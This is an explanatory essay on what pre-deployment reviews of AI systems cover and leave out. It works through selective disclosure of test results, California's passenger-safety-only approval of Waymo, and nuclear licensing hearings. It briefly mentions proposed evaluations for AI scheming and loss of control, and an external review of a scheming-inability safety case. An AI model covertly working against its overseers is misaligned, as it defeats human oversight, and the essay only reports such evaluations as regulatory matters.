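# What regulators review before an AI system is deployed, and what they leave out

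## What a deployment review decides and how its scope is set

A deployment review is a public body's examination of whether a developer may, or should, release an AI system or put it into service. The system may be a fleet of driverless taxis or a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law sets its own threshold). Some reviews can block a release, while others only inform the government, the public or the developer. Similar reviews existed before AI. In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and proposals for reviewing AI often borrow from these agencies.

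A review's scope is the set of systems, hazards, activities and evidence it covers, together with the standard the reviewer applies to them. Scope can be narrow. For example, California approved Waymo's robotaxis after looking only at passenger safety, and the US federal review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409 is a test of hacking ability. A good result from a review like these supports a decision to deploy only if nothing outside the scope would have changed that decision. Much of the argument over deployment reviews is about whether anyone has grounds for believing that.

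### Licences, voluntary tests, publication and later intervention

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a product until a public body has approved it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this approval regulation and takes the FAA, the FDA and the NRC as its models. A product can need approval at more than one stage. The FAA, for example, issues one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for manufacturing copies of it. The developer has to make the case for approval, and the agency can withhold it until the developer fills any gaps in the application.

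A voluntary test lets officials examine a system but not block its release. In July 2026 the US government was close to finalizing a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). Open questions still included the review procedure, the definition of a frontier model and whether the framework was truly voluntary. That last question is a fair one to ask about any such scheme, since a company may find it hard to refuse a government that is also its customer.

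Where the law only requires developers to publish information, no one has to approve an AI system before it is deployed. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-AI laws of this type, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks (a company's own account of how it manages severe risks) and incident reporting. Outside readers can criticise what a developer publishes, but they usually can't make the developer answer questions it left out.

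A power to intervene after release lets a public body suspend or withdraw a system already in use. Officials then have evidence from real operation, which no earlier test can fully match, but sometimes they have it because someone has already been harmed. A jurisdiction can have one or several of these powers, so the grading scheme in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats approval or filing requirements, arrangements for suspension or withdrawal, and company disclosures separately.

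### Five choices that fix the scope

Whatever the legal form, somebody has to make five choices before a review can begin. Often a legislature makes most of them years earlier.

- Which systems? Lawmakers usually answer with a threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, drew its line at a training cost of $100 million, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts. A cheaper model with the same abilities would have fallen outside.
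- Which hazards? Safety engineers start by describing the system and its setting and then listing what could go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that work on frontier AI concentrates instead on catastrophic misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and on a few dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons.
- Which activities? A proposed US law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, provides for enforcement only when a company releases a system externally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a company could use the same system internally, whatever its capabilities, beyond the reach of enforcement.
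- Which evidence? California's SB 53, the transparency law now in force, requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of risk. It does not require the evaluation data behind them, Kwon and Casper note.
- Which standard? A draft bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would let the US government prohibit a model's release or use only on an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A month earlier Senate negotiators wanted a power to block "unsafe" models, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

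Regulators can also choose to review activities that come before release, such as training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a process in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each one, and eventually might need approval to begin.

A review that covers a wide range of hazards can still achieve little if its rules aren't enforced where those hazards arise. The Risk Evaluation Act would have evaluators look for scheming (a model covertly working against its overseers) and for loss of human control. Kwon and Casper observe that these dangers are especially relevant to internal use, because companies often run models internally with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as permission to write to the company's code or launch training runs. But the bill omits enforcement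 for internal use, where these hazards are most likely to appear.

### From the hazards reviewed to the decision

Written out, the reasoning that leads from a narrow review to a release has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer has acceptably controlled every hazard that the review covered.
2. Whatever the review left out is immaterial, or another body has settled it.
3. Therefore the system is ready to deploy.

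"Material" here means that something could change the decision if the reviewer considered it, and "settled" means that another body has examined the matter and found it acceptable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The argument above is valid if "ready to deploy" means that no material hazard remains open. If the developer has dealt with everything inside the scope, and nothing outside it matters or remains unsettled, no such hazard can be left.

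Soundness is harder to establish because a review produces evidence about the hazards it covers, but little or no evidence for its statement about what it left out (the assumption about exclusions). Suppose a reviewer tests a model for hacking ability but not for whether it could help someone make a pathogen. If the model is poor at biology, or a health agency has already tested it, the assumption holds and the decision to deploy is right. But the hacking test doesn't show whether either is true.

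A critic who finds a hazard missing from a review has shown that the argument for deployment is incomplete, but not that the system is dangerous. Many exclusions are harmless, such as leaving seat colour out of a robotaxi review. To make a stronger case, the critic needs some reason to think that the hazard could change the decision and that nobody else has dealt with it.

A regulator can defend a narrow scope by arguing that the excluded question is too minor to affect the decision. This argument is often right, but the regulator has to examine the question at least briefly before making it, because a reviewer who knows nothing about a hazard can't judge its size. Several excluded questions may also affect the decision together, even if none would alone.

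A regulator can also defend leaving a question out of its review by replying that another body has the authority to handle it. But that body may never use its authority, or may use it only after the system is released, and two agencies can each assume the other has examined the hazard. The defence succeeds when the other body has reached a finding about the system in the use under review.

The regulator can also narrow its conclusion to what the review examined, for example by finding the system "acceptably safe for passengers" instead of "ready to deploy". Outside reviewers gave Google DeepMind similar advice about a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they found the headline claim broader than the supporting argument and evidence, and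 recommended either narrowing the claim or adding argument to cover the rest. Narrowing the conclusion fixes the problem for a published document, but it may not for a permit. If the law turns the finding "safe for passengers" into permission to operate, that permission still depends on the assumption about exclusions, which is now in the statute instead of the regulator's report.

There are also practical reasons to limit a review's scope. Reviewers are experts in only some hazards; an engineer who can judge braking distances may be unable to assess effects on labour markets. A broader review also takes more time and money. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) cites the American licensing of NuScale, a designer of small nuclear reactors, which involved $500 million and 4,000 formal requests for additional information. An American executive order of May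 2025 now caps reviews of new reactors at 18 months. The same paper attributes the cost to the formal exchange of documents between organisations, not to slow work inside the agency. If so, reviewing fewer hazards would save only part of it. An agency also has only the powers that a legislature gave it, so one whose statute confines it to vehicle safety cannot refuse a permit because of job losses, even serious ones.

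These are good reasons for running a narrow review, but they are not evidence for the assumption about exclusions. For example, a shortage of biologists explains why an agency did not study a biological hazard, but it does not make the hazard any smaller.

### The requirement of total evidence

In the 1940s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out the requirement of total evidence. Under this rule, anyone judging how probable a hypothesis is should use all the relevant evidence available, and so may leave out a fact only if it is irrelevant or unavailable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that Carnap regarded this as a rule for applying inductive logic, not as part of the logic itself.

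*Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) gives an example that shows the reason for the rule. Almost all streptococcus infections clear up quickly with penicillin, and John Jones has received penicillin for one, so he is almost certain to recover quickly. Yet Jones may also belong to a group in which almost nobody recovers quickly, which would make him almost certain not to. Both arguments start from true premises, so a person who could choose which facts to mention could make either outcome look nearly certain.

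Hempel also states when an omission is harmless. Write *c(h, e)* for the degree to which evidence *e* supports hypothesis *h*, and divide the total evidence into a part that the reviewer uses, *e₁*, and a remainder, *e₂*. The reviewer may drop the remainder on condition that

*c(h, e₁ and e₂) = c(h, e₁)*,

that is, if adding it back would leave the probability where it was. Materiality is a looser test, since a fact can move the probability a little without moving the decision.

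Hempel adds that valid deductions meet Carnap's requirement automatically, because no further evidence can weaken a conclusion that true premises guarantee. The deployment argument is valid, but nobody knows its premises for certain. Reviewers infer from tests, incident records and documents that a developer has controlled a hazard. These inferences are inductive, so the requirement applies to them in full.

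A court can break the rule by ignoring evidence it already has. *The principle of total evidence reprised* (Taroni, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) discusses a murder trial in Venice. One laboratory found no DNA profile on a necklace from the defendant's flat. Months later a second laboratory found the victim's profile on it, though nobody could rule out contamination. A fingermark in the victim's blood matched neither the defendant nor the victim, the shoe-marks at the scene did not match the defendant's shoes, and tests of the defendant's belongings found no trace of the victim's blood. By the paper's account, the court considered only the second DNA result and imposed a life sentence. Taroni and colleagues accept cost as a reason not to seek more evidence, but here the laboratories had already done the tests, and considering the results would have cost almost nothing.

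Reviewers of AI systems are often worse placed than that court, because the developer runs many of the tests and decides which results to hand over. A small calculation gives the size of the problem. Suppose that the prior chance that a system is unsafe is 10%. A safe system passes a certain test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 50% of the time. The developer runs the test once, would have reported the result either way, and reports a pass. By Bayes' rule the chance that the system is unsafe is now

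(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.050 / 0.905 ≈ 5.5%.

Now let the developer run five independent tests and show the reviewer a single pass, keeping the other results private. An unsafe system yields at least one pass in five with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.969. A safe system does so almost always (1 − 0.05⁵). The chance that the system is unsafe, after the reviewer has seen the pass, is

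(0.10 × 0.969) / (0.10 × 0.969 + 0.90 × 1.000) ≈ 9.7%.

In a batch of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be unsafe. If each system is tested once and the result is reported honestly, 50 of the unsafe systems and 855 of the safe ones pass, so about 5.5% of passing systems are unsafe. If developers privately test each system up to five times and show only a pass, 97 of the unsafe systems and practically all of the 900 safe ones pass. The pass then hardly separates the two groups, and about 9.7% of passing systems are unsafe. A reviewer prepared to accept a 6% chance of an unsafe system should approve in the first case and refuse in the second, but sees the same certificate in both.

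Full reporting of the five tests would have told the reviewer far more:

| What the reviewer knows | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prior | 10% |
| One test, honestly reported: a pass | 5.5% |
| Five private tests, one pass shown | 9.7% |
| All five results: five passes | 0.4% |
| All five results: four passes, one failure | 7.9% |
| All five results: one pass, four failures | 99.8% |

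The 9.7% is an average over every record the developer might be hiding, from no failures to four. The figures assume that repeated tests give independent results. If repeating the test on the same system always gave the same result, the developer would have nothing to select from in five attempts, and the displayed pass would be as strong evidence as a pass from a single attempt. Real tests fall between these two cases.

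A reviewer may not know which situation applies. If honest single testing and five private attempts seem equally likely, a displayed pass leaves the chance at about 7.7%, and a developer that tested once and reported honestly is suspected because of what others have done. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a general version of this problem, in which one party publicly runs an experiment, can then run more in private, and discloses only the outcomes it likes. Private testing doesn't hurt the tester when the other side knows the maximum number of extra experiments, because the tester can disclose that many results and so prove that nothing is missing. It does hurt the tester when the number is uncertain and the tester would benefit from selective disclosure. This suggests that a reliable count of the tests can be as useful to a reviewer as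 another test result.

### Withheld, never gathered, or ruled out

Information can be missing from a review because the developer withheld it, nobody gathered it, or the rules excluded it.

Withheld information is material information that the developer has and the reviewer lacks. The developer may have left it out deliberately, carelessly or under a claim of confidentiality. The reason affects how much the developer is to blame, but the effect on the decision is the same. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a team runs three trials of an AI system and publishes only the one with a positive result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, tries to uncover such results by having developers state whether they ran an evaluation on earlier versions of a model and did not report it. A duty to disclose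 may not be enough without enforcement. Dai and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that had to report results to the FDA in 2018 and 2019, in which only 40.9% met the one-year deadline.

A disclosure rule can only reveal results from tests that have been run. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes asked whether the maxim that one should use all the information one has needed a second, that one should get all the information one can. Disclosure rules that serve the first maxim can work against the second by discouraging testing. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, models a company that tests a product and a regulator with a higher safety standard that decides whether the product stays on the market. If the regulator sees every test, the company may stop testing early because it fears a mildly bad result, which would lead the regulator to withdraw the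 product when the company would still want to sell it. If testing is private, the company keeps testing and discloses bad results when they are strong enough that it also wants the product withdrawn.

In Herresthal's model, private testing leaves the regulator worse off when the two standards are close. When they are far apart and the regulator initially leans toward keeping the product, both the regulator and the company do better with private testing. The result assumes that the company would pull its own product if it found it dangerous enough, which a reviewer cannot take for granted. Still, the result is a reason to pair any duty to report tests with a duty to run them.

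A reviewer may have information that the law or its mandate bars it from using in the decision. The statistician Dennis Lindley, quoted by Taroni and colleagues, thought that cost should be the only ground for excluding evidence from a trial, and noted that English law went further by excluding evidence of a defendant's bad character. Other exclusions protect something besides accuracy. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, examines the apparent conflict between Carnap's rule and political demands for anti-discrimination, which concern information such as an applicant's sex. A legislature may likewise have sound reasons for keeping a question away from a safety regulator. More testing or more candour from the developer will not then bring the question into the decision. That would require a change in the regulator's mandate or a finding by another body with power over the release.

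## California's approval of Waymo: a review limited to passenger safety

In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from two state agencies before it can charge for rides in a car with no driver. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicle may use public roads, and under what conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousines and other hired cars, licenses the passenger service. On 10 August 2023, the CPUC licensed Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected that driverless cars were blocking traffic and hindering firefighters. The CPUC agreed that such incidents were hazardous, but it was assessing whether Waymo had a reasonable plan for protecting passengers, and it found that Waymo did.

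### Two agencies and a decision from 2020

A manufacturer first applies to the DMV for a permit, describing the car's operational design domain, meaning the places, times, speeds and weather in which it will drive. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV grants the permit once it has the required information and is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The manufacturer must go back to the DMV before its cars drive in a new area.

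The CPUC set its own requirements in a November 2020 order known as the Deployment Decision. The order's first goal was to protect passengers. The other three were to spread the technology's benefits (including to people with disabilities), improve transport for poorer communities, and cut emissions. Because the DMV already handled road safety, the CPUC required companies only to hold a DMV permit and address matters specific to carrying passengers.

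Companies soon relied on this division of work. In 2021 San Francisco questioned whether cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, could respond to sirens and officers' hand signals. Cruise (2021) replied that these were questions of technical performance for the DMV, and that the DMV had shown it was satisfied when it issued a permit.

When the CPUC voted 3–1 in August 2023 to let Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, the company could already offer them there for free at any hour, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). A refusal would therefore have left those cars on the streets. But a company has little reason to run a large fleet for free, and the city was worried about growth. In a motion asking the CPUC to suspend the approval, San Francisco predicted that incidents would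 rise at least in proportion to the number of cars.

### What the CPUC checked

The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's application, describes two checks. The first was whether Waymo had sent in everything the Deployment Decision asks for. An applicant must hold a DMV deployment permit and attest that a representative vehicle has driven on California roads for at least 30 days since the DMV issued it. It must explain how it will tell passengers that the car has no driver and how they can accept or decline the ride. It must also submit a Passenger Safety Plan, which has to describe how the company will:

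- minimise the risks to passengers of riding without a driver;
- prevent and respond to assault and harassment in shared rides;
- respond to unsafe situations inside or outside the car, such as a hostile person;
- teach passengers about the technology and the safety procedures;
- help customers find, enter and leave the right car;
- let passengers contact the company during a ride and get a full and timely answer;
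- collect, answer and keep complaints;
- make all these measures work for passengers with disabilities.

Waymo did not offer shared rides, so it could skip the second item. The CPUC found the plan complete because it addressed all the other items.

Second, the CPUC checked whether the strategies in the plan were a reasonable way to protect passengers in the service Waymo proposed, and found them "generally reasonable". It mentioned Waymo's quick replies to riders during trips, its protocols for adverse events, and a roof display that helps riders find their car and warns other road users when someone is getting in or out. This test gave the CPUC some room to reject a poor plan, but it covered only procedures. The rules did not require the cars themselves to reach any level of performance. In 2020 the CPUC had declined to set performance targets, choosing to collect reports from the companies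 instead, and said it would revisit targets when the industry was more mature.

The CPUC's decision on Cruise the same day shows what the lack of a threshold meant in practice. Cruise could already charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and wanted to operate across the city at all hours. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) recounts the city's evidence that callers to 911 reported 92 unplanned stops by automated vehicles between 29 May and 31 December 2022, the large majority involving Cruise. The city also reported that Cruise cars had obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, run over a fire hose and driven into an emergency scene.

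CPUC staff can settle some requests like Cruise's themselves, but they sent this one to the commissioners because it raised policy concerns. The commissioners approved it on the same grounds as Waymo's, that the plan was complete and reasonable, although the two companies had visibly different records. Regulators suspended Cruise's permit less than three months later, after a crash in October 2023.

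### How the CPUC handled San Francisco's protest

San Francisco's transport agencies and its Mayor's Office of Disability protested Waymo's application in January 2023. They objected to what the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's buses and light rail, called blanket approval for unlimited commercial service. The city wanted the CPUC to create measures of readiness for driverless service and give the public at least 30 days to review the results before any expansion. It also asked the CPUC to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in set steps.

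The CPUC's rules allow protests on the grounds that an application contains material errors or omissions, or that approval would break a statute or a CPUC order. Parties cannot use a protest to try to reopen an earlier order or to object purely on policy grounds. Staff decided that San Francisco had done both, and treated its protest as a "response", a comment that cannot force a hearing. The CPUC still answered the points raised by San Francisco, Los Angeles and the California Transit Association.

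| Objection | The CPUC's answer in August 2023 |
|---|---|
| Stopped cars block traffic, buses and light rail | This is a hazard, but Waymo's plan has procedures for unplanned stops and the rules set no performance criteria |
| Cars interfere with firefighters and other responders | This is also a hazard, but the city's reports are "anecdotes" and do not change the findings |
| The public sees company data only in redacted form | Waymo followed the procedure for claiming confidentiality; the CPUC will consider such claims later |
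| Service should expand in steps | The 2020 decision prescribes no steps, and the DMV approves the operational design domain |
| The CPUC should set performance standards first | A rulemaking is the place to develop policy |
| Cities should have authority over the service | The CPUC will not delegate its authority; cities can enforce traffic law |
| The CPUC should review environmental effects first | The service will generate the data needed to judge whether a review is necessary |

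Some of these answers are hard to reconcile with another passage in the same resolution, where the CPUC wrote that "public safety is passenger safety and vice versa" and formally found that the two are interdependent. Its reasons are persuasive. A car that stops unexpectedly in a bad place endangers its own passengers as well as other people, and San Francisco has more than 400 light rail crossings controlled only by stop or yield signs. If the CPUC was right, it could not fully assess passenger safety without also assessing how the cars behaved around everyone else.

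So the approval depended on the assumption about exclusions, particularly the claim that the DMV had settled the rest. There is a good case for that claim, because state law makes the DMV responsible for the safe operation of automated vehicles and requires companies to have plans for dealing with the police. The DMV can also suspend a permit if the cars' performance shows they are unsafe, which automatically stops the passenger service too.

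The DMV issued its permit before Waymo applied to the CPUC in December 2022, so the DMV could not have considered the incidents that the city reported in 2023. Its test also concerns the risk of accidents and injuries, so a car that stops gently in front of a fire engine might pass even if it delays the crew on the way to a fire. The CPUC cited the DMV's authority over road safety but did not cite any DMV finding about obstructed transit or emergency crews.

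### Anecdotes and redacted data

The CPUC reasonably objected to the city's evidence. Calls to 911 are a poor measure of how often cars block a street, since people may report a stranded robotaxi when they would ignore a stranded van. The count also leaves out the distance the cars had driven, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. San Francisco acknowledged that most of the incidents it had documented did not involve Waymo, and that it lacked the data to tell whether Waymo's cars performed better or had driven fewer miles.

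The companies had better data. They sent the CPUC quarterly reports but claimed confidentiality, so the city saw only redacted versions. Even the unredacted reports did not cover unplanned stops, because the CPUC had not asked about them. The DMV had not pressed for openness either. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that when someone requested Waymo's crash data from the DMV in 2021, the agency invited Waymo to ask a court to block the release of the full crash reports.

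In effect, the CPUC faulted San Francisco for relying on anecdotes when it had not required anyone to collect better data. It had begun to address this in May 2023, when its staff proposed new rules for reporting incidents and stoppages. San Francisco asked the CPUC to wait for those rules before deciding on Waymo, or else to limit the service's scale, hours and location, but the CPUC approved the service without doing either.

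Better data might not have changed the outcome. Even if Waymo had submitted a perfect log showing that its cars blocked an emergency vehicle every week, its application would still have been complete, because the Deployment Decision sets no maximum number of such events. Staff might have concluded that a plan with such results was not reasonable, but the resolution gives no figure at which they would have done so. Without a threshold, evidence can be highly relevant to safety and still have no bearing on the decision. For a permit like this one, a duty to disclose would have to come with a rule for how the reviewer uses the disclosures.

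The CPUC can also act on incidents after granting a permit, by investigating the company and modifying, suspending or revoking the permit. San Francisco argued that the CPUC should already have used such powers. In its application for a rehearing, the SFMTA counted more than 50 occasions on which automated vehicles had impeded first responders and almost 600 incidents on the streets. It complained that the CPUC had neither investigated them nor limited the service.

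### The dispute over crash rates

San Francisco also argued that Waymo's cars appeared to have a higher rate of injury collisions than average human drivers. The CPUC had written that Waymo's driverless cars in California had been in no injury collisions, and the city answered that federal data listed at least four. These statements could both be true, because all four reports mentioned a safety driver in the car and the CPUC was counting only trips without one. In three of the four collisions, another vehicle had hit the Waymo car from behind. In the fourth, according to Waymo, its car had not touched anything.

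By the CPUC's account, the city's comparison seemed to rest on two of these collisions, over six months and an estimated 1.9 million miles. The city scaled the figure up to 100 million miles and compared it with a national average, without adjusting for the kind of road or for whether the area was urban or rural. The CPUC objected to the lack of adjustment and to the small sample, and the arithmetic supports it on the sample. Two collisions in 1.9 million miles come to

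2 / 1.9 ≈ 1.05 per million miles, or about 105 per 100 million.

That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two collisions in the city. If collisions occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 380 per 100 million miles, so the fleet could be far safer or far more dangerous than the average.

The same reasoning limits what anyone could conclude from Waymo's clean record. Imagine a driverless fleet that has covered 1.9 million miles, and suppose its true rate really is the 105 that the city's figures imply. The expected number of injury collisions is then two, and the chance of seeing none is

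e⁻² ≈ 13.5%.

A record with no injuries over that distance would therefore be mildly reassuring, but it could not rule out the injury rate the city feared. The CPUC called Waymo's record good and the city's analysis insufficiently rigorous. Both descriptions are defensible, but neither establishes how safe the cars were. The CPUC could approve the permit without knowing this, because its rules did not make approval depend on it.

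### The appeal ruling

San Francisco took the CPUC to court. At a hearing in November 2024, the city's lawyers argued that "there are no guardrails" on Waymo's service (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*). On 14 January 2025, the California Court of Appeal ruled for the CPUC in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*.

The law firm Perkins Coie explains in *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* how deferential the court's ruling was. The state constitution created the CPUC, and courts strongly presume that its findings are correct. They reverse a decision like this one only if "no reasonable person could reach the conclusions it did".

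The city mainly argued that the CPUC had considered passengers and neglected its duty to the wider public. The court answered that the CPUC had chosen this focus in the Deployment Decision because the DMV had its own duty to ensure road safety, which it had fulfilled. It considered the CPUC's reliance on the DMV reasonable because the DMV knew far more about the safety of automated vehicles. It also said the CPUC did not have to reconsider the policy choices in the Deployment Decision, which nobody had challenged.

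San Francisco's agencies had, however, asked the CPUC to rehear the Deployment Decision soon after it was issued, as a filing published by the SFMTA shows. The court presumably meant that no one had challenged the decision in court. The city also had little evidence to present in 2020. Robotaxi companies gave their first public rides in San Francisco only in February 2022, according to *San Francisco files lawsuit to pump brakes on robotaxis* (Wessling, 2024). In its 2023 protest, the SFMTA wrote that "no one anticipated the kind of street obstructions" that followed. By the time the city had incidents to report, the CPUC was treating the scope of its review as settled.

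Rules like this make sense because a company could hardly plan a service if the agency reconsidered its basic policy with every application. But they work best when the agency regularly reviews that policy against new evidence, and the CPUC had left that review to a rulemaking with no fixed end date.

The court also sided with the CPUC on crash rates. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) reports that the three judges rejected the city's "extrapolated number" because it came from a limited data set and ignored differences such as whether people were driving in rural areas. They agreed that the small number of driverless incidents, and their minor nature, adequately supported the finding that Waymo had a good safety record. The city had also pointed to traffic violations by Waymo's cars, but the court replied that these were isolated and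 that the CPUC refuses or revokes a permit only for repeated or egregious violations.

The court held that the CPUC's narrow review was lawful. It was not asked to decide whether approving unlimited service was the best choice for safety. Under the same standard of review, it could well have upheld a cap on Waymo's fleet based on the same evidence, provided the CPUC had the power to impose one and explained its reasons. American courts have similarly deferred to the nuclear regulator on what it may keep out of its licensing hearings.

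### What changed in 2024, 2025 and 2026

The CPUC addressed data reporting first. In November 2024, 15 months after approving Waymo's permit, it adopted an amended version of its staff's 2023 proposal. The *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to report incidents and stoppages in more detail, so regulators should no longer have to depend on 911 calls to learn that a car has stopped in the road.

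The permit review hardly changed. CPUC staff approved Waymo's expansion into parts of Los Angeles in March 2024, and the commissioners upheld the approval in June after several objectors asked for a review. Staff approved another expansion, including San José, in May 2025. Each time, the DMV approved the larger area before the CPUC reviewed an updated Passenger Safety Plan. The CPUC opened a new rulemaking on automated passenger service in August 2025 to continue the work of the old one.

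The problem of stopped cars returned with the power cuts that began in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. According to the SFMTA's February comments (SFMTA, 2026), the CPUC asked companies and others how the resulting stoppages had affected police, fire and other emergency services. In a filing dated 30 January, the SFMTA (2026) wrote that the city was still analysing what had happened.

Two days before that filing, Waymo had applied to carry passengers in more of Northern and Southern California and in a new vehicle, the Ojai. San Diego's public transport agency protested that Waymo's cars could block streets or trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco power cuts. It also raised the effect on taxi drivers and the lack of local control. The CPUC's staff ruled the protest outside the permitted grounds, as they had in 2023. They sent road safety questions to the DMV and policy questions to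 the new rulemaking, and added that the 2023 resolutions had already dealt with some of San Diego's arguments. They approved the application on 14 August 2026.

On 1 May the staff asked Waymo to explain how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protected riders during major disruptions. Unions had filed a complaint against Waymo at the CPUC in March. The *Appendix to Complaint* includes Waymo's safety plans and a 2016 plan from an Uber subsidiary about unaccompanied minors. It is unclear whether the complaint prompted the staff's questions.

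Waymo replied two weeks later with details of its age checks, its detection of children inside the car and its incident response teams. The staff had asked about riders, but Waymo's answer on disruptions also covered public safety. So by asking, a reviewer with a narrow remit could still get information that the company had left out of its first application. However, the staff found only that the answer was "responsive". They did not set a time limit for clearing a blocked street or judge whether Waymo could meet one.

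In September 2026 a commissioner proposed the first set of rules from the new rulemaking, and the CPUC could adopt them in October at the earliest. Most of the proposal, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), concerns administration. More companies would have to publish their operational design domains, and those serving airports would have to address the particular risks to passengers there. Los Angeles had asked that companies be required to attest again to 30 days of driving before carrying passengers on new types of road, such as freeways. The proposal rejects this on the grounds that a company already in service has shown that its vehicles have road experience. It sets no performance threshold or limit on fleet size, but the rulemaking remains open.

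One part of the proposal would make the CPUC slightly less dependent on the DMV. If the DMV suspends a company's permit and later restores it, the company would also have to show CPUC staff that it had fixed the problem that led to the suspension. Staff would then decide whether the passenger service could resume. If the fix materially changed how the company protects passengers in driverless cars, the company would need approval for a new safety plan.

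The DMV and the state legislature went further on the hazards that San Francisco had raised. On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted new rules that give local officials more power over robotaxis during emergencies, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the rules also let police send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars commits a moving violation. Asperin (2026), in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, writes that the related law, Assembly Bill 1777, allows police to cite manufacturers and requires companies to keep their cars out of emergency geofences.

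In 2023, the CPUC told cities worried about traffic and safety that they could enforce the law themselves. San Francisco replied that it lacked the tools to do so. Even Cruise, which argued that enforcement was the city's job, claimed only that officials could issue citations for non-moving violations. The state has since created a way to deal with moving violations, which suggests that the city was right and that the CPUC had relied on powers that local police did not fully have.

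The governor signed another law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as setting new emergency response requirements for companies. From 2028, a company can face a penalty of up to $10,000 if its vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). This gives companies a reason to move stranded cars quickly, but a fire can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes, and the penalty applies only after a car has obstructed responders. The CPUC still does not have to consider a company's record of blocking fire engines when it decides whether to let that company carry passengers in another city.

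## American nuclear licensing: safety questions kept out of the hearing

The California court that upheld Waymo's permit accepted that one agency could leave road safety to another. American courts have had to decide more directly, in nuclear licensing, whether a regulator may exclude a safety question from the proceeding that authorises a plant to operate. At the time of those rulings, a company needed a construction permit and then an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in the mid-1970s. Section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act required a public hearing before the construction permit, and another before the operating licence if someone with an interest at stake asked for one. A licensing board heard evidence on the issues objectors raised and decided whether there was "reasonable assurance" that the plant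 could run without endangering the public. If the board authorised a licence, NRC staff carried out final tests before the NRC issued it.

### Emergency exercises

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that "almost total confusion" had dominated the emergency response outside the plant. In 1980 the NRC made emergency planning a condition of an operating licence. Before a new plant could run at full power, the company and state and local authorities had to rehearse their plans in a full-scale exercise. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judged whether the plans for the surrounding area were adequate, and the NRC based its own finding on FEMA's.

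In July 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) removed emergency preparedness exercises from licensing hearings. The exercises were still required before full-power operation, and the NRC would still rely on the results, but a licensing board could authorise the licence without seeing them. The NRC wanted to hold exercises close to the opening date, when it thought they would be more meaningful, and considered it impractical to keep a hearing open until then. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the change in court.

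In the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the change by two votes to one. Judge Wald's opinion reasons as follows:

1. Section 189(a) gives the public a right to a hearing on the granting of a licence. It draws no line between the board's authorisation and the NRC's later issue of the licence.
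2. When a statute requires a hearing, the agency must generally let the parties submit and challenge evidence on every material issue of fact.
3. The NRC conceded that it relied on the exercises when deciding whether to issue a licence, so the results were material.
4. The NRC therefore could not remove them from the hearing.
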